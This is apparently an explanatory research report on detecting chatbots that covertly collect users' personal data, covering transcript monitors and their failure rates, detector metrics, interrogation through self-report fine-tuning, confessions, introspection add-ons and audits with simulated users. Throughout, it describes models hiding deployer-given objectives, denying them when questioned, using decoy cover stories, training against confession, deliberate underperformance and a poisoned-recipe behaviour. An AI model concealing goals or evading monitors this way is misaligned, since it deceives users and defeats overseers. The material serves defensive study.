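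Some steering is visible only over many turns. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a paper on chat-based crime, notes that rule-based filters typically read messages one at a time, so they miss a series of harmless-looking messages that together show malicious intent. Language models can read the whole conversation, but they may still struggle when the evidence is spread out. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) reports that AI agents reliably found dark patterns visible on a web page. They did worst on patterns that emerge only through interaction, with F1 scores of 0.67 for privacy settings that are hard to navigate and 0.55 for hidden information.

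Other evidence appears only when someone compares many conversations. A tutor that offers to email one guide has done nothing unusual. If it makes the offer in nine conversations out of ten, whatever the subject, and never offers to show the guide in the chat, the deployer may be using the offer to collect email addresses. This comparison requires access to the logs, which a platform may have but a single user does not.

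### Why finding personal data is not enough

Zhan and colleagues checked two data-extraction tools against a researcher's hand coding of 1,612 turns from their trial. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. NuExtract, the language model they used to count disclosures, scored 0.818, while Microsoft Presidio, an older tool, scored 0.32.

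The kinds of data may explain part of the gap, because older tools tend to be better at finding formatted items such as phone numbers than details such as hobbies. NuExtract's score also reflects agreement with only one person, though this matters less because the trial used NuExtract to compare chatbots.

Even a perfect extraction tool could not show that a chatbot had elicited the data. People volunteer so much to ordinary assistants that a detector treating every disclosure as evidence of elicitation would wrongly flag most of those assistants. It would also miss failed attempts at elicitation, which made up more than half of the email-task conversations in *Spilling the Beans*.

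Zhan and colleagues argue that detectors need to account for context, because the same disclosure may be acceptable in one conversation and not in another. They warn that this is difficult with a reciprocal chatbot, because its sympathetic replies can make the disclosure seem appropriate. Extraction tools could still be useful as a first step for finding disclosures. Another program could then check who raised the subject and whether the task required that detail.

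### Precision, recall and F1

A detector can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, counted both when choosing a model for a program that warns users about dark patterns in a chatbot's replies. They tested nine models on 90 replies each, 30 of which the script required to contain a dark pattern, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced these results:

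| | Dark pattern in the script | No dark pattern in the script |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 55 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. Here it is 28 out of 33, or 85%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, which is 28 out of 30, or 93%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 score of 0.89. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high score by doing well on only one. The weakest of the nine models found all 30 dark patterns but also flagged 54 of the 60 other replies. Its recall was 100%, its precision 36% and its F1 score 0.53.

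That score is hardly better than the F1 score of 0.50 that comes from flagging all 90 replies. If half the replies had contained dark patterns, flagging them all would have given 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little without knowing how common real cases were in the test.

The 0.89 also somewhat overstated the model's performance, because the researchers chose the model for doing best on these particular replies. They then used it in an experiment in which 150 people each received 28 replies, 10 with a scripted dark pattern. For each person, it missed an average of 1.3 dark patterns and raised 4.4 false alarms, giving a recall of 87% and a precision of only about 66%. The chatbot did not always follow the script, but this explains few of the false alarms. When two researchers checked a sample, each found a dark pattern in only 2% of the replies that were supposed to have none.

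### The monitor that flagged nothing

*Spilling the Beans* used GPT-4.1 as a monitor that read each finished conversation without seeing the tutor's system prompt. It scored each conversation from 0 (certain that nothing was suspicious) to 100 (certain that the assistant had done something unacceptable). At every flagging threshold tried from 10 to 80, the monitor flagged none of the email-task conversations, so its recall and F1 score were both zero.

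With only 20 conversations, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 16%. But it is more striking because the threshold was low enough for even mild suspicion to count. The monitor did little better when the tutor had to work a suspicious link into the lesson, flagging 5% of those conversations at a threshold of 20 and none at 50.

The result may understate how well monitors work, because the researchers chose hidden objectives that would be hard to detect. They wanted to see whether questioning the model would help where monitoring fails. The zero therefore can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would miss covert elicitation in general.

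The email tactic also looked innocent under the monitor's instructions. They allowed tool use and discussion of personal topics when relevant, and counted behaviour as suspicious only if "sensitive information is being shared externally or used in some other nefarious way". The tutor sent the user a guide that the user had agreed to receive, which these rules allowed. The monitor was also supposed to look for anything the user would find concerning, but it could not see why the deployer wanted the address.

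A monitor could instead check whether the assistant needed the email address and whether it had offered another way to get the guide. This might catch the tactic, but it would probably also flag some honest tutors that email guides. The study did not test such a monitor, so it doesn't show how many false alarms there would be.

### Detectors for social engineering

Researchers have also built detectors for social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or doing something unsafe. *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) examines language models as both attackers and defenders, using simulated conversations about academic work and recruitment. Its detector, ConvoSentinel, combined several components and originally used GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the final decision. ConvoSentinel is now mainly useful as a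 baseline for later systems.

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested an updated ConvoSentinel on 1,350 new simulated conversations. In 900 of them, a language model posed as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. In the other 450, it played the same roles without a malicious goal. Another model played the target, whose personality was described by traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

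The researchers compared ConvoSentinel with general-purpose models and with their own system, SE-OmniGuard.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-family model, no examples | 57.8% | 0.271 |
| Llama 3 8B, shown two examples | 58.0% | 0.679 |
| Best version of ConvoSentinel | 68.0% | 0.640 |
| SE-OmniGuard | 81.3% | 0.815 |

The scores are consistent with a test set in which half the conversations were malicious. Flagging every conversation in such a set would give an F1 score of 0.667, so Llama 3's 0.679 is weak, as its 58% accuracy suggests. By contrast, the GPT-4o-family model's scores imply that it raised no false alarms but caught only about 16% of the malicious conversations.

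The existing detectors performed worst when the attacker gained the target's trust without openly asking for sensitive information. Failed attacks were easier to detect because the attacker often kept making obvious requests. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely too much on whether sensitive information is exchanged. A chatbot that spends several turns being sympathetic before it asks for anything would therefore be harder for them to detect.

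SE-OmniGuard uses small models to examine such things as the target's personality, the attacker's strategy and the information exchanged, and another model to combine their findings. This helped with the trust-building conversations, but the researchers had given the system the target's personality and a fixed list of attack strategies. A real monitor would have to infer the personality, and models did this poorly in the interview study described earlier.

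SE-OmniGuard's scores also imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations, including about four in ten of those with an honest funding agency. The test doesn't show how SE-OmniGuard would handle a chatbot like the mortgage tutor, which gives real help and has an ordinary reason to talk to the user.

### Hidden commercial goals

Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a deployer with a hidden objective. They had 15 models act as a company's assistant and, in some conditions, told them to steer customers towards a particular choice. In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a commercial goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

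The researchers collected 619,600 assistant replies about 540 everyday decisions. The assistants were steering choices, not collecting personal data, but the detection problem is similar because the detector sees only the conversation. One task was to tell whether a reply promoting an option exploited something the customer had disclosed or argued from the option's merits. On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the best detector trained for this task was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

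The monitor in *Spilling the Beans* was also a general-purpose model working from instructions. A detector trained on examples of elicitation might therefore do better, but neither study tested one.

Another experiment shows why a detector needs to compare the assistant's words with the user's. Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, for example changing "money is tight" to "money is not an issue", and kept the reply the same. They then selected 4,226 replies that were exploitative as a response to only one of the two versions. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time.

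The detectors missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. For the nine freely downloadable models, they missed 15% to 29% of these cases, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite, for example that they felt calm. The researchers suggest that a comforting sentence and a manipulative one may use much the same words. If so, reciprocal chatbots would be hard to detect for the same reason.

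Telling whether the deployer had ordered the behaviour was harder still, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. The researchers measured how often a detector rated an instructed reply as more suspicious than an uninstructed one. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on assistants with no instruction to hide the goal scored over 93% on similar assistants. When assistants were told to hide the goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 61% for the downloadable models and 53% for OpenAI and Google models that the detectors were not trained on. Two people who tried 50 such cases were right 56% and 66% of the time.

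Training on a mixture that included hidden goals raised the 53% to 84%. Detectors trained on some ways of hiding the goal could also partly cope with a new one, but they still did worse than on familiar ones. A deployer who hides the goal in a way the detector has not seen would therefore have an advantage.

Similarly, a detector might establish that the mortgage tutor keeps steering people towards an emailed guide, but not whether the company told it to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their commercial goals, so that nobody would need to infer them. Their experiment used single replies to invented customers choosing between two options. Longer conversations would give a detector more evidence, but that evidence could be harder to piece together.

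### Warning users in time

A monitor that reads finished conversations may help a platform remove a chatbot, but by then the deployer already has the user's data. To protect the user, the monitor has to warn them before they send the message containing it. AI Watchdog checks each chatbot reply as it arrives. When it detects a dark pattern, a cartoon dog next to the chat barks and asks the user to reconsider.

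Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested the program with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a manipulative chatbot. People who received no help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered suggestions, compared with 53.7% for those who received warnings they could dismiss. Requiring a written response to each warning, or explaining dark patterns beforehand, did not significantly reduce this rate, though each group had only 30 people. Warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation, since 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves.

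None of AI Watchdog's five categories is specific to requests for personal data. The closest is "sneaking", in which the chatbot introduces a topic the user never raised as if it followed naturally. This resembles the gradual changes of topic that a chatbot can use to elicit personal details. Sneaking was also hard for people to identify. In a sample of eight replies scripted to contain it, one researcher identified it in five and the other in seven.

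Models also differ greatly in how readily they intervene. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models read 300 simulated conversations about renting a home, 240 of which were scams. During each conversation, the model could let it continue, recommend checking something, warn the user or stop it. The share of scams in which a model intervened at least once ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the models.

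A model that warns about everything would have a 100% intervention rate, so Xu and colleagues also measured false alarms on the 60 legitimate conversations, whether the first intervention came before the risky request, and whether the model identified the right problem. Models sometimes warned the user for the wrong reason, or recognised the problem but gave no warning. A test of monitors for covert elicitation could use the same measures, but check whether the warning came before the user disclosed the data. A vague warning after the mortgage tutor offers its guide might not help much, whereas pointing out that the guide could be posted in the chat would give the user an easy alternative.

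### When covert chatbots are rare

Tests usually contain a far higher proportion of malicious cases than a detector would encounter in real use. When real cases are rare, most of the chatbots a detector flags can be honest. In an invented example, a platform hosts 10,000 chatbots, of which 50 covertly elicit personal data. A detector that catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the honest chatbots would flag 40 malicious chatbots and about 500 honest ones.

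| | Covert | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 498 | about 538 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,452 | about 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the roughly 538 flagged chatbots are covert, a precision of about 7%. On a test set containing equal numbers of covert and honest chatbots, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. Its F1 score would be 0.86 on the test set but 0.14 on the platform.

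The platform could not fairly remove a chatbot just because the detector flagged it, since more than nine in ten flagged chatbots would be honest. But the flags would still save work, because reviewers could find 40 of the 50 covert chatbots by examining about 538 instead of all 10,000. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. If the rate were 19%, as SE-OmniGuard's scores imply, reviewers would have to examine about 1,900 honest chatbots.

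Checking several conversations from each chatbot could reduce these errors. Suppose the 80% and 5% rates apply to single conversations, and the platform flags a chatbot only if the detector marks at least five out of ten as suspicious. If the detector's mistakes were independent across conversations, the platform would catch over 99% of the covert chatbots and, on average, wrongly flag fewer than one of the 9,950 honest ones.

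In practice, the detector's mistakes across one chatbot's conversations would not be independent. A clinic's honest chatbot that asks every patient for a date of birth might trigger the same false alarm every time, while a covert chatbot might use a style that the detector always misses. Reading more conversations wouldn't correct either mistake. The platform would need other evidence, such as the system prompt or a record of where the data goes.

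## Asking the model about its hidden objective

A monitor that reads only the conversation has to infer what the deployer told the chatbot to do. The model has those instructions, so a platform could try asking it. This method, called interrogation, involves systematically questioning a model about its goals and conduct after it finishes a task. Its main weakness is that the model can lie.

### Why an ordinary model may deny it

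Models give the deployer's instructions priority over the user's, so a deployer can instruct one to deny that it has a data-collecting goal. In the email task, the tutor's instructions were to give innocent explanations if questioned. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan) reports that when GPT-4.1 was asked whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user, it denied this every time, in all four of the study's tasks.

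An honest tutor would also deny having a hidden objective, so a denial from an ordinary model is almost no evidence that it doesn't have one. An admission is stronger evidence, and some models admit to hidden objectives more readily than others. Without any special training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives, depending on the task, while GPT-4.1 revealed none.

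### Training on deliberate errors

Self-report fine-tuning is meant to make the model answer such questions honestly. The training data uses 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each question appears twice, which makes 770 two-turn examples.

One question asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. In one example, the assistant correctly answers "necrosis", and when the user asks if that was true, it says yes. In the other, it answers "apoptosis", which is programmed cell death, and then admits the answer was false. The training covers both turns, so the model learns to make the error as well as to admit it.

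None of the examples mentions a hidden objective, a system prompt or an email address. The researchers wanted to see whether a habit of admitting small factual errors would carry over to much more serious concealment. On new questions of the same type, the trained model gave false answers 39% of the time. When asked about an answer, it correctly reported whether the answer was true 96% of the time.

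### What the questioning revealed

The researchers added questions to the end of each finished conversation, including those in which the model had no hidden objective, and left the system prompt in place. To detect an objective, they asked the model to choose between two statements, such as that it did or did not have hidden goals beyond helping the user. To find out what the objective was, they asked four questions. The model first chose an answer about whether it was pursuing a secret objective, then completed a sentence stating the objective, and then answered two questions about further details. The model denied having a secret objective more often when the first question was open-ended.

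They asked the questions ten times for each conversation. They had divided each objective into three details, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of the ten rounds.

| Hidden objective | F1 score for detecting it | Details recovered | Details recovered with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book American Airlines flights | 0.97 | 55% | 40% |
| Share a person's location | 0.99 | 100% | 95% |
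| Obtain the user's email address | 0.98 | 55% | 7% |
| Send a suspicious link | 0.98 | 28% | 13% |

The average F1 score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after. The untrained model revealed none of the details, even when the researchers inserted an admission into the conversation as though the model had made it.

The three details in the email task were that the tutor wanted the user's address, wanted to confirm the address worked, and was avoiding a direct request. Recovering 55% means the questioning typically produced one or two of these. An investigator would most need to know that the tutor wanted the address, but *Spilling the Beans* doesn't report how often that detail came up.

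The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers gave the model a decoy objective, a harmless cover story to use if it accidentally revealed that it had a second goal. The tutor's decoy was that it wanted to promote its own note-taking features. The decoy cut the details recovered in the email task from 55% to 7% but made no significant difference in the other three tasks. The cover story may have worked well because promoting a feature is a believable goal for a tutor, though the researchers didn't test this.

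Even with the decoy, about three-quarters of the email task's details came up in at least one of the ten rounds. But an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have to separate these details from the cover story and anything the model made up.

The wording of the question also mattered. On the email task, the F1 score was 0.86 when the researchers asked whether the model was being fully honest and transparent, and 0.62 when they asked whether it was doing anything that could cause harm. For the suspicious link, the F1 score for the question about harm was only 0.07. The researchers suspect that earlier training makes models especially reluctant to call themselves harmful. Some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful, so the model could have denied causing harm without lying.

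A small change in the question's wording may also have greatly increased the false alarms. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0% to 1%, but its table of answers shows false admissions in 21 of 200 answers (10.5%) from tutors with no hidden objective in the email task. The rate was 11% in the link task and zero in the other two. These counts match the F1 scores for a question about pursuing a "secret objective", including the 0.93 for the email task. The 0% to 1% rate therefore probably applies only to the question about "hidden goals", which produced the 0.98.

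The 200 answers also came from only 20 conversations, ten from each. Two or three unusual conversations could account for nearly all of the 21 false admissions, so neither rate is precise.

### Why the model had to make the errors itself

The researchers also trained a version of the model only on the admissions. Its training examples included the same wrong answers, but it did not learn to produce them. In two of the four tasks, this version was much worse at revealing that it had a hidden objective, and it revealed no details in any of the four.

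The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already admitted this kind of error almost perfectly, so training on the admissions alone taught it little. Training a model on the false answers without the admissions reduced its accuracy in reporting whether an answer was true from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on both therefore taught the model to be honest when the false answers alone would have made it less so.

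Another experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually giving the same wrong answer. The researchers trained one version to call an answer true when the model believed it, even though it was wrong. They trained another to call an answer true only when it was correct, which contradicted the model's beliefs. The version that reported its beliefs kept much of the ability to reveal hidden objectives, while the other mostly lost it. The habit of reporting what the model believes seems to carry over to revealing hidden objectives.

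The admissions also had to be reliable, since reversing a random 10% of them weakened the effect. Mixing the examples with an equal amount of ordinary training data did not weaken it, and increased the number of details recovered.

Adding a system prompt to the training examples had less predictable results. When the prompt described an assistant that values honesty above all else, the model revealed 65% of the email task's details despite the decoy, up from 7%. But in the location task with a decoy, the same prompt reduced the share of details revealed from 95% to 28%. When the prompt simply told the model to admit factual errors, it revealed none of the email task's details, even without a decoy. The researchers suggest that the model learns less from the examples when an instruction already explains its behaviour. A platform would therefore need to test any such change on many kinds of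 objective, since a change that helps reveal one can make another harder to find.

### What the training costs

The model gave false answers to 39% of simple questions, so a company could hardly offer it to customers as a tutor. However, it showed no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge. It did tend to give short answers, and it reasoned step by step only when prompted.

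The training also made the model less likely to follow deployers' instructions. The researchers wrote 247 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that forbids personal opinions and a user who asks for one. The model followed the system prompt in 72% of cases before training and 61% afterwards. An honest deployer would lose some control over its chatbot, including whether it follows rules that protect users.

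The model's loss of obedience raises a doubt about the main result. The hidden objective came with an instruction to keep it secret, so a model could reveal it out of disobedience rather than honesty. The part of the training that made the admissions carry over, teaching the model to give false answers, also made it less obedient. The researchers think disobedience contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause.

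The experiment with hard questions supports them. Both versions learned from the same mixture of true and false answers and differed only in what they said about those answers afterwards. If learning to give false answers were enough to make a model reveal its objective, both versions should have revealed theirs. A cleaner test would use a hidden objective that the model could reveal without breaking an instruction.

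Self-report fine-tuning doesn't stop the model from pursuing its objective either. The trained tutor still obtained email addresses and was questioned only after the conversation.

To avoid these drawbacks, a company could leave the public chatbot unchanged and train a separate copy for auditing. The copy would read the original's conversations and answer questions as if it had taken part in them. When the researchers tested this arrangement, the average F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the resistance to decoys disappeared. Without a decoy, the copy recovered 50% of the email task's details, about the same as before, but only 15% of the airline task's, down from 55%. The researchers don't know why the copy did worse.

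### Who could question a chatbot

A model provider such as OpenAI, or a platform that hosts other companies' chatbots, could use an auditing copy if it stores the conversations and system prompts. Suppose it questions all 10,000 chatbots from the earlier example, 50 of which covertly elicit personal data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an F1 score of 0.98 means the questioning finds about 97% of the covert ones. The table compares these rates with those for the "secret objective" question in the email task.

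| | 97% found, 1% false alarms | 96% found, 10.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Covert chatbots flagged | about 49 | 48 |
| Honest chatbots flagged | about 100 | about 1,045 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 33% | about 4% |

At the better rates, about one flag in three is correct, compared with one in 14 for the invented detector in the earlier example. Reviewers could realistically check 150 chatbots by hand. At the worse rates, about one flag in 23 is correct.

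Both columns use results from a model that received the training before carrying out the task. With an F1 score of 0.90, the auditing copy could miss 18% of hidden objectives and raise no false alarms, or find them all and wrongly flag 22% of honest chatbots. On the imaginary platform, every flag would be correct in the first case, but only about one in 45 flags would be correct in the second.

Honest chatbots in real use may also cause more false alarms than the honest ones in the study, which had no secrets. Many companies tell their chatbots to keep the system prompt confidential or to mention the company's own products first. A model trained to be frank might reasonably describe such an instruction as a hidden goal. The platform would then need the follow-up questions to find out what the goal was, and those are less reliable than the simple test of whether one exists.

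A more direct option is to have a program check the system prompt for instructions to collect personal data, since a platform that questions the model as the researchers did already has the prompt. The study doesn't show that questioning works better than reading the prompt, because the monitor that flagged none of the email-task conversations had not seen the prompt, while the model under questioning had. Questioning might reveal more than reading the prompt if a deployer spread its instructions across a long prompt or worded them innocently, but the study's prompts stated the objective openly.

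A user of someone else's chatbot can't use this method. They can type the same questions, but the deployer's model, which has probably had no such training, will answer them. A user could save the conversation and show it to a trained copy elsewhere, but without the system prompt, the copy would have no more information than a transcript monitor. The method also can't be used on a downloaded model that a deployer runs on its own computers, unless someone can compel the deployer to hand over its records.

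### Confessions and reports during a task

OpenAI has tried a related method on its own models. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version in which a model answers, then writes a separate report, called a confession, stating whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. The training rewards the report's honesty independently of the answer's quality, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 produced confessions in a quarter of its training on tasks. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse the training further and make a preliminary comparison between confessions and monitoring the model's written reasoning.

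Training improved the confessions somewhat, but GPT-5 already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI had not designed the tests to make the model lie about its conduct. The improvement may therefore come as much from more thorough reports as from greater honesty. These tests provide little evidence about a chatbot whose deployer has ordered it to deny everything.

A method that reports misconduct during the task could be more useful to someone about to type an email address. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes training GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to send a report whenever they behave deceptively. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the training used about 400 pairs of examples per model, from 45 simulated settings in which the model had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The models also reported misconduct they had no instructions to commit. In one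 case, a model sent confidential information to a competitor and reported itself. A platform that received such a report from the mortgage tutor could interrupt the conversation before the user gave her address. However, this would work only if the deployer used a model with this training, and the deployer would have good reason to choose one without it.

### Objectives learned in training

*Spilling the Beans* tested only objectives set by a system prompt. A model that learned its objective through fine-tuning might be unable to describe it, in which case making the model more honest would not help.

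More recent studies do test this situation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret political loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess these behaviours.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used these models to test a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on to make each model report its own. An automated investigator that used the add-on identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and an attempt succeeded if any was right. A platform that had to act on a single guess would presumably do worse.

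Shenoy and colleagues also tested a copy of the model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, an Anthropic study in which researchers tried to discover an objective that others had trained into a model. The model had learned to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, and showed this in 52 behaviours. Its answers disclosed two of these behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it, but never the objective that connected them. A model trained to collect phone numbers might similarly disclose that it often offers reminders, without revealing that it does so to get the user's number.

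The add-on also reports behaviours that models don't have. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from models that were doing this and in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't. With rates this close, most flags would be false on a platform where few chatbots have hidden objectives.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the add-on with seven behaviours. One was adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes while giving safe recipes for everything else. The add-on's rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to almost zero, depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of the time it described a behaviour the model didn't have.

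Their alternative trains a new add-on for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers would have this data because the customers upload it, but when a deployer fine-tunes a downloaded model privately, only the deployer has the data.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) also puts the honest reporting in an add-on, which reviews the model's answer after the model has written it. Because the public model doesn't change, this approach avoids the false answers and lost obedience of self-report fine-tuning. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite a 96% detection rate on a version of the model from the Anthropic study. This is the strongest result for an objective learned in training, but it covers only one kind of hidden objective.

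*Did you lie?* (2026) found less encouraging results when it put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and trained behaviours to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's answers were unreliable both before and after training with a hidden objective. Some of its wrong answers may therefore reflect poor self-knowledge rather than concealment, and an investigator cannot tell which from the answers alone.

Nobody appears to have trained a chatbot to collect personal data and then tested whether questioning it could reveal that objective. The objective could be especially hard to find if the training conversations never state it. Each conversation would show a helpful assistant and a user who happens to give a phone number, so the model could learn the pattern without learning to describe it as a goal.

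## Testing chatbots before and after publication

Even if a model can't describe its goal, the goal may show in how it treats its users. Testers can pose as customers, talk to a chatbot many times, and check whether it keeps steering them towards giving the same kind of personal data. The platform that hosts the chatbot can do this before and after publication. Outsiders can do it too, but with less information.

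### What a platform can inspect

Users see a chatbot's name, description and replies. The platform also has the system prompt, any files the deployer uploaded, and the settings for connected tools. OpenAI calls the custom chatbots in its store GPTs, and their connections to outside services Actions. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro et al., 2026) explains that the creator of an Action lists the data it can send, such as a location or an email address. When the model uses the Action, it takes this data from what the user has typed.

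A reviewer could read this list before anyone has used the chatbot. If a recipe chatbot has a field for a phone number, its creator should be able to explain why. The mortgage tutor's field for an email address would look normal, though, because the tutor needs it to send the guide. The reviewer has to read the system prompt to find out that the company has told the tutor to hide its reasons.

The platform can see which server receives the data, but not always where it goes next. Many GPTs connect to go-betweens such as Zapier, where one request can trigger several other services. The platform also has the logs it needs to compare many users' conversations.

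Outsiders have much less information. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested GPTs on the assumption that outsiders can't see their system prompts, files or Actions. Carrillo and colleagues obtained descriptions of Actions for thousands of GPTs, partly by collecting listings in April 2024, but they didn't have the system prompts. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own website, testing from outside may be the only option.

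### An audit with simulated users

Nobody appears to have published an audit that combines all of the following steps, though most of them have precedents. For the mortgage tutor, an audit could work like this:

1. The testers write down what the task needs. Explaining mortgages may need a rough income, but it doesn't need an email address.
2. They invent users, each with a name, job, income, phone number and working email address. A language model plays each user, asks ordinary questions, and gives a detail only when the conversation leads to it.
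3. They run the same conversation many times, because a chatbot's replies vary.
4. They set up a comparison tutor with the same model and task but without the suspected goal, and send the same users to it.
5. Someone who doesn't know which tutor is which reads the transcripts. For each personal detail, this reader notes who raised the subject, whether the task needed the detail, and whether the tutor offered another way to get the help.
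6. The testers check the invented users' inboxes for several months.

The number of test runs needed depends on how often the chatbot tries to obtain personal data. If it seeks an email address in 45% of conversations, testers who do five runs will miss this only about 5% of the time. If it does so in 5% of conversations, testers who do ten runs will miss it 60% of the time, and they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

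The comparison tutor shows what the model does without the company's goal. Suppose the company's tutor offers to email a guide in 18 of 20 conversations. If the comparison tutor does so in two, the company's instructions are the likely cause. If it does so in 17, the model probably offers guides even without those instructions. A platform can build the comparison by copying the real system prompt and deleting the suspect lines. An outsider has to write a prompt from the public description, so some of the difference could come from harmless instructions the outsider doesn't know about.

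Simulated users may give their details more or less readily than real people, which was a serious limitation of the email task in *Spilling the Beans*. This matters less in an audit, because the testers want to know what the chatbot tries to obtain, whether or not the user provides it.

To check what happens to personal data after the conversation, the testers can give the mortgage tutor an email address that they give to nobody else. If a mortgage broker writes to it, the address must have left the tutor somehow. The testers should make the address hard to guess and keep a few similar addresses that they give to nobody. If those also receive messages, a spammer is probably guessing addresses.

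A broker's message doesn't show who passed the address on. The company may have sold it, or a tracking script on the page may have copied it. An empty inbox proves even less, because the company may wait a year before selling the address, or use it to match the user with advertising records without ever sending an email. Vekaria and colleagues used their own addresses and phone numbers to follow the trade in leads from web forms, but no one seems to have published a similar test of chatbots.

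### What happened with voice apps

Researchers ran automated tests on a similar scale before today's chatbots existed. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant let outside developers publish voice apps, called skills on Alexa and actions on Google Assistant. Developers usually kept the code on their own servers, so testers had to talk to an app to find out what it did.

Amazon and Google both reviewed apps before publication, but their reviews missed many violations. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), researchers submitted apps that deliberately broke the rules. Amazon approved all 234 skills, and Google approved 148 actions, 39% of those submitted.

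*SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested apps that were already public. Its program talked to 28,904 Amazon skills and 1,897 Google actions, and found that 1,141 of them, just under 4%, requested private information without following the rules for developers. It also found 68 apps that kept listening after the user had told them to stop.

*SkillDetective* describes a larger test of 54,055 skills and 5,583 actions in 2020 and early 2021. A program opened each app with a phrase from its listing, identified the type of question the app asked, and gave an answer to keep the conversation going. It answered open questions using invented profiles containing names, ages and addresses. When a question had several possible answers, it chose one, saved the others, and restarted the app later to try them. It then searched the app's replies for signs of data collection, such as the word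 "your" with a type of personal data, or stock questions like "how old are you".

Outside the children's and health categories, 480 skills and 61 actions asked for personal data in conversation. Developers were allowed to do this if they published an accurate privacy policy, but 171 of the skills had no policy. Another 104 had policies that left out some of the data, and the developers of 12 denied in their policies that they collected it. Amazon did not allow children's skills to collect any personal data, but 34 of 3,617 did. Nineteen of them asked for it in their first reply, so a reviewer who opened the skill would have heard the request.

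Later work found that some developers may have broken the rules by copying others. *SkillScanner* (2023) examined code that developers had published, found 1,328 violations among 786 skills, and traced 32% of the violations to copied code, some of it from Alexa's official accounts. Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) collected 199,295 Alexa skills and found bad privacy practices in about 43% of those that asked for permission to access personal information.

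These methods suit voice apps better than chatbots. The apps asked for data openly, so a search for certain phrases could catch them, but a covert chatbot may never ask. Most apps also followed a script with a limited number of branches. On 100 skills known to collect data, SkillDetective reached 92% of the steps that researchers had mapped by hand. Nobody can make such a map for a chatbot that writes each reply afresh. SkillDetective also went no more than seven steps into most apps to save time, because most violations came early. A chatbot that helps or sympathises first may not seek personal data until later.

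### Audits of custom chatbots

Carrillo and colleagues came closest to testing where chatbot data goes. They started with 343,122 GPTs, found 8,192 with at least one Action, and could reliably read the list of items that 5,286 of these could send. Together, those 5,286 GPTs could send 44,102 items, 35% of which a trained classifier labelled as personal or sensitive. The classifier's F1 score was 0.87 on average and higher for email addresses.

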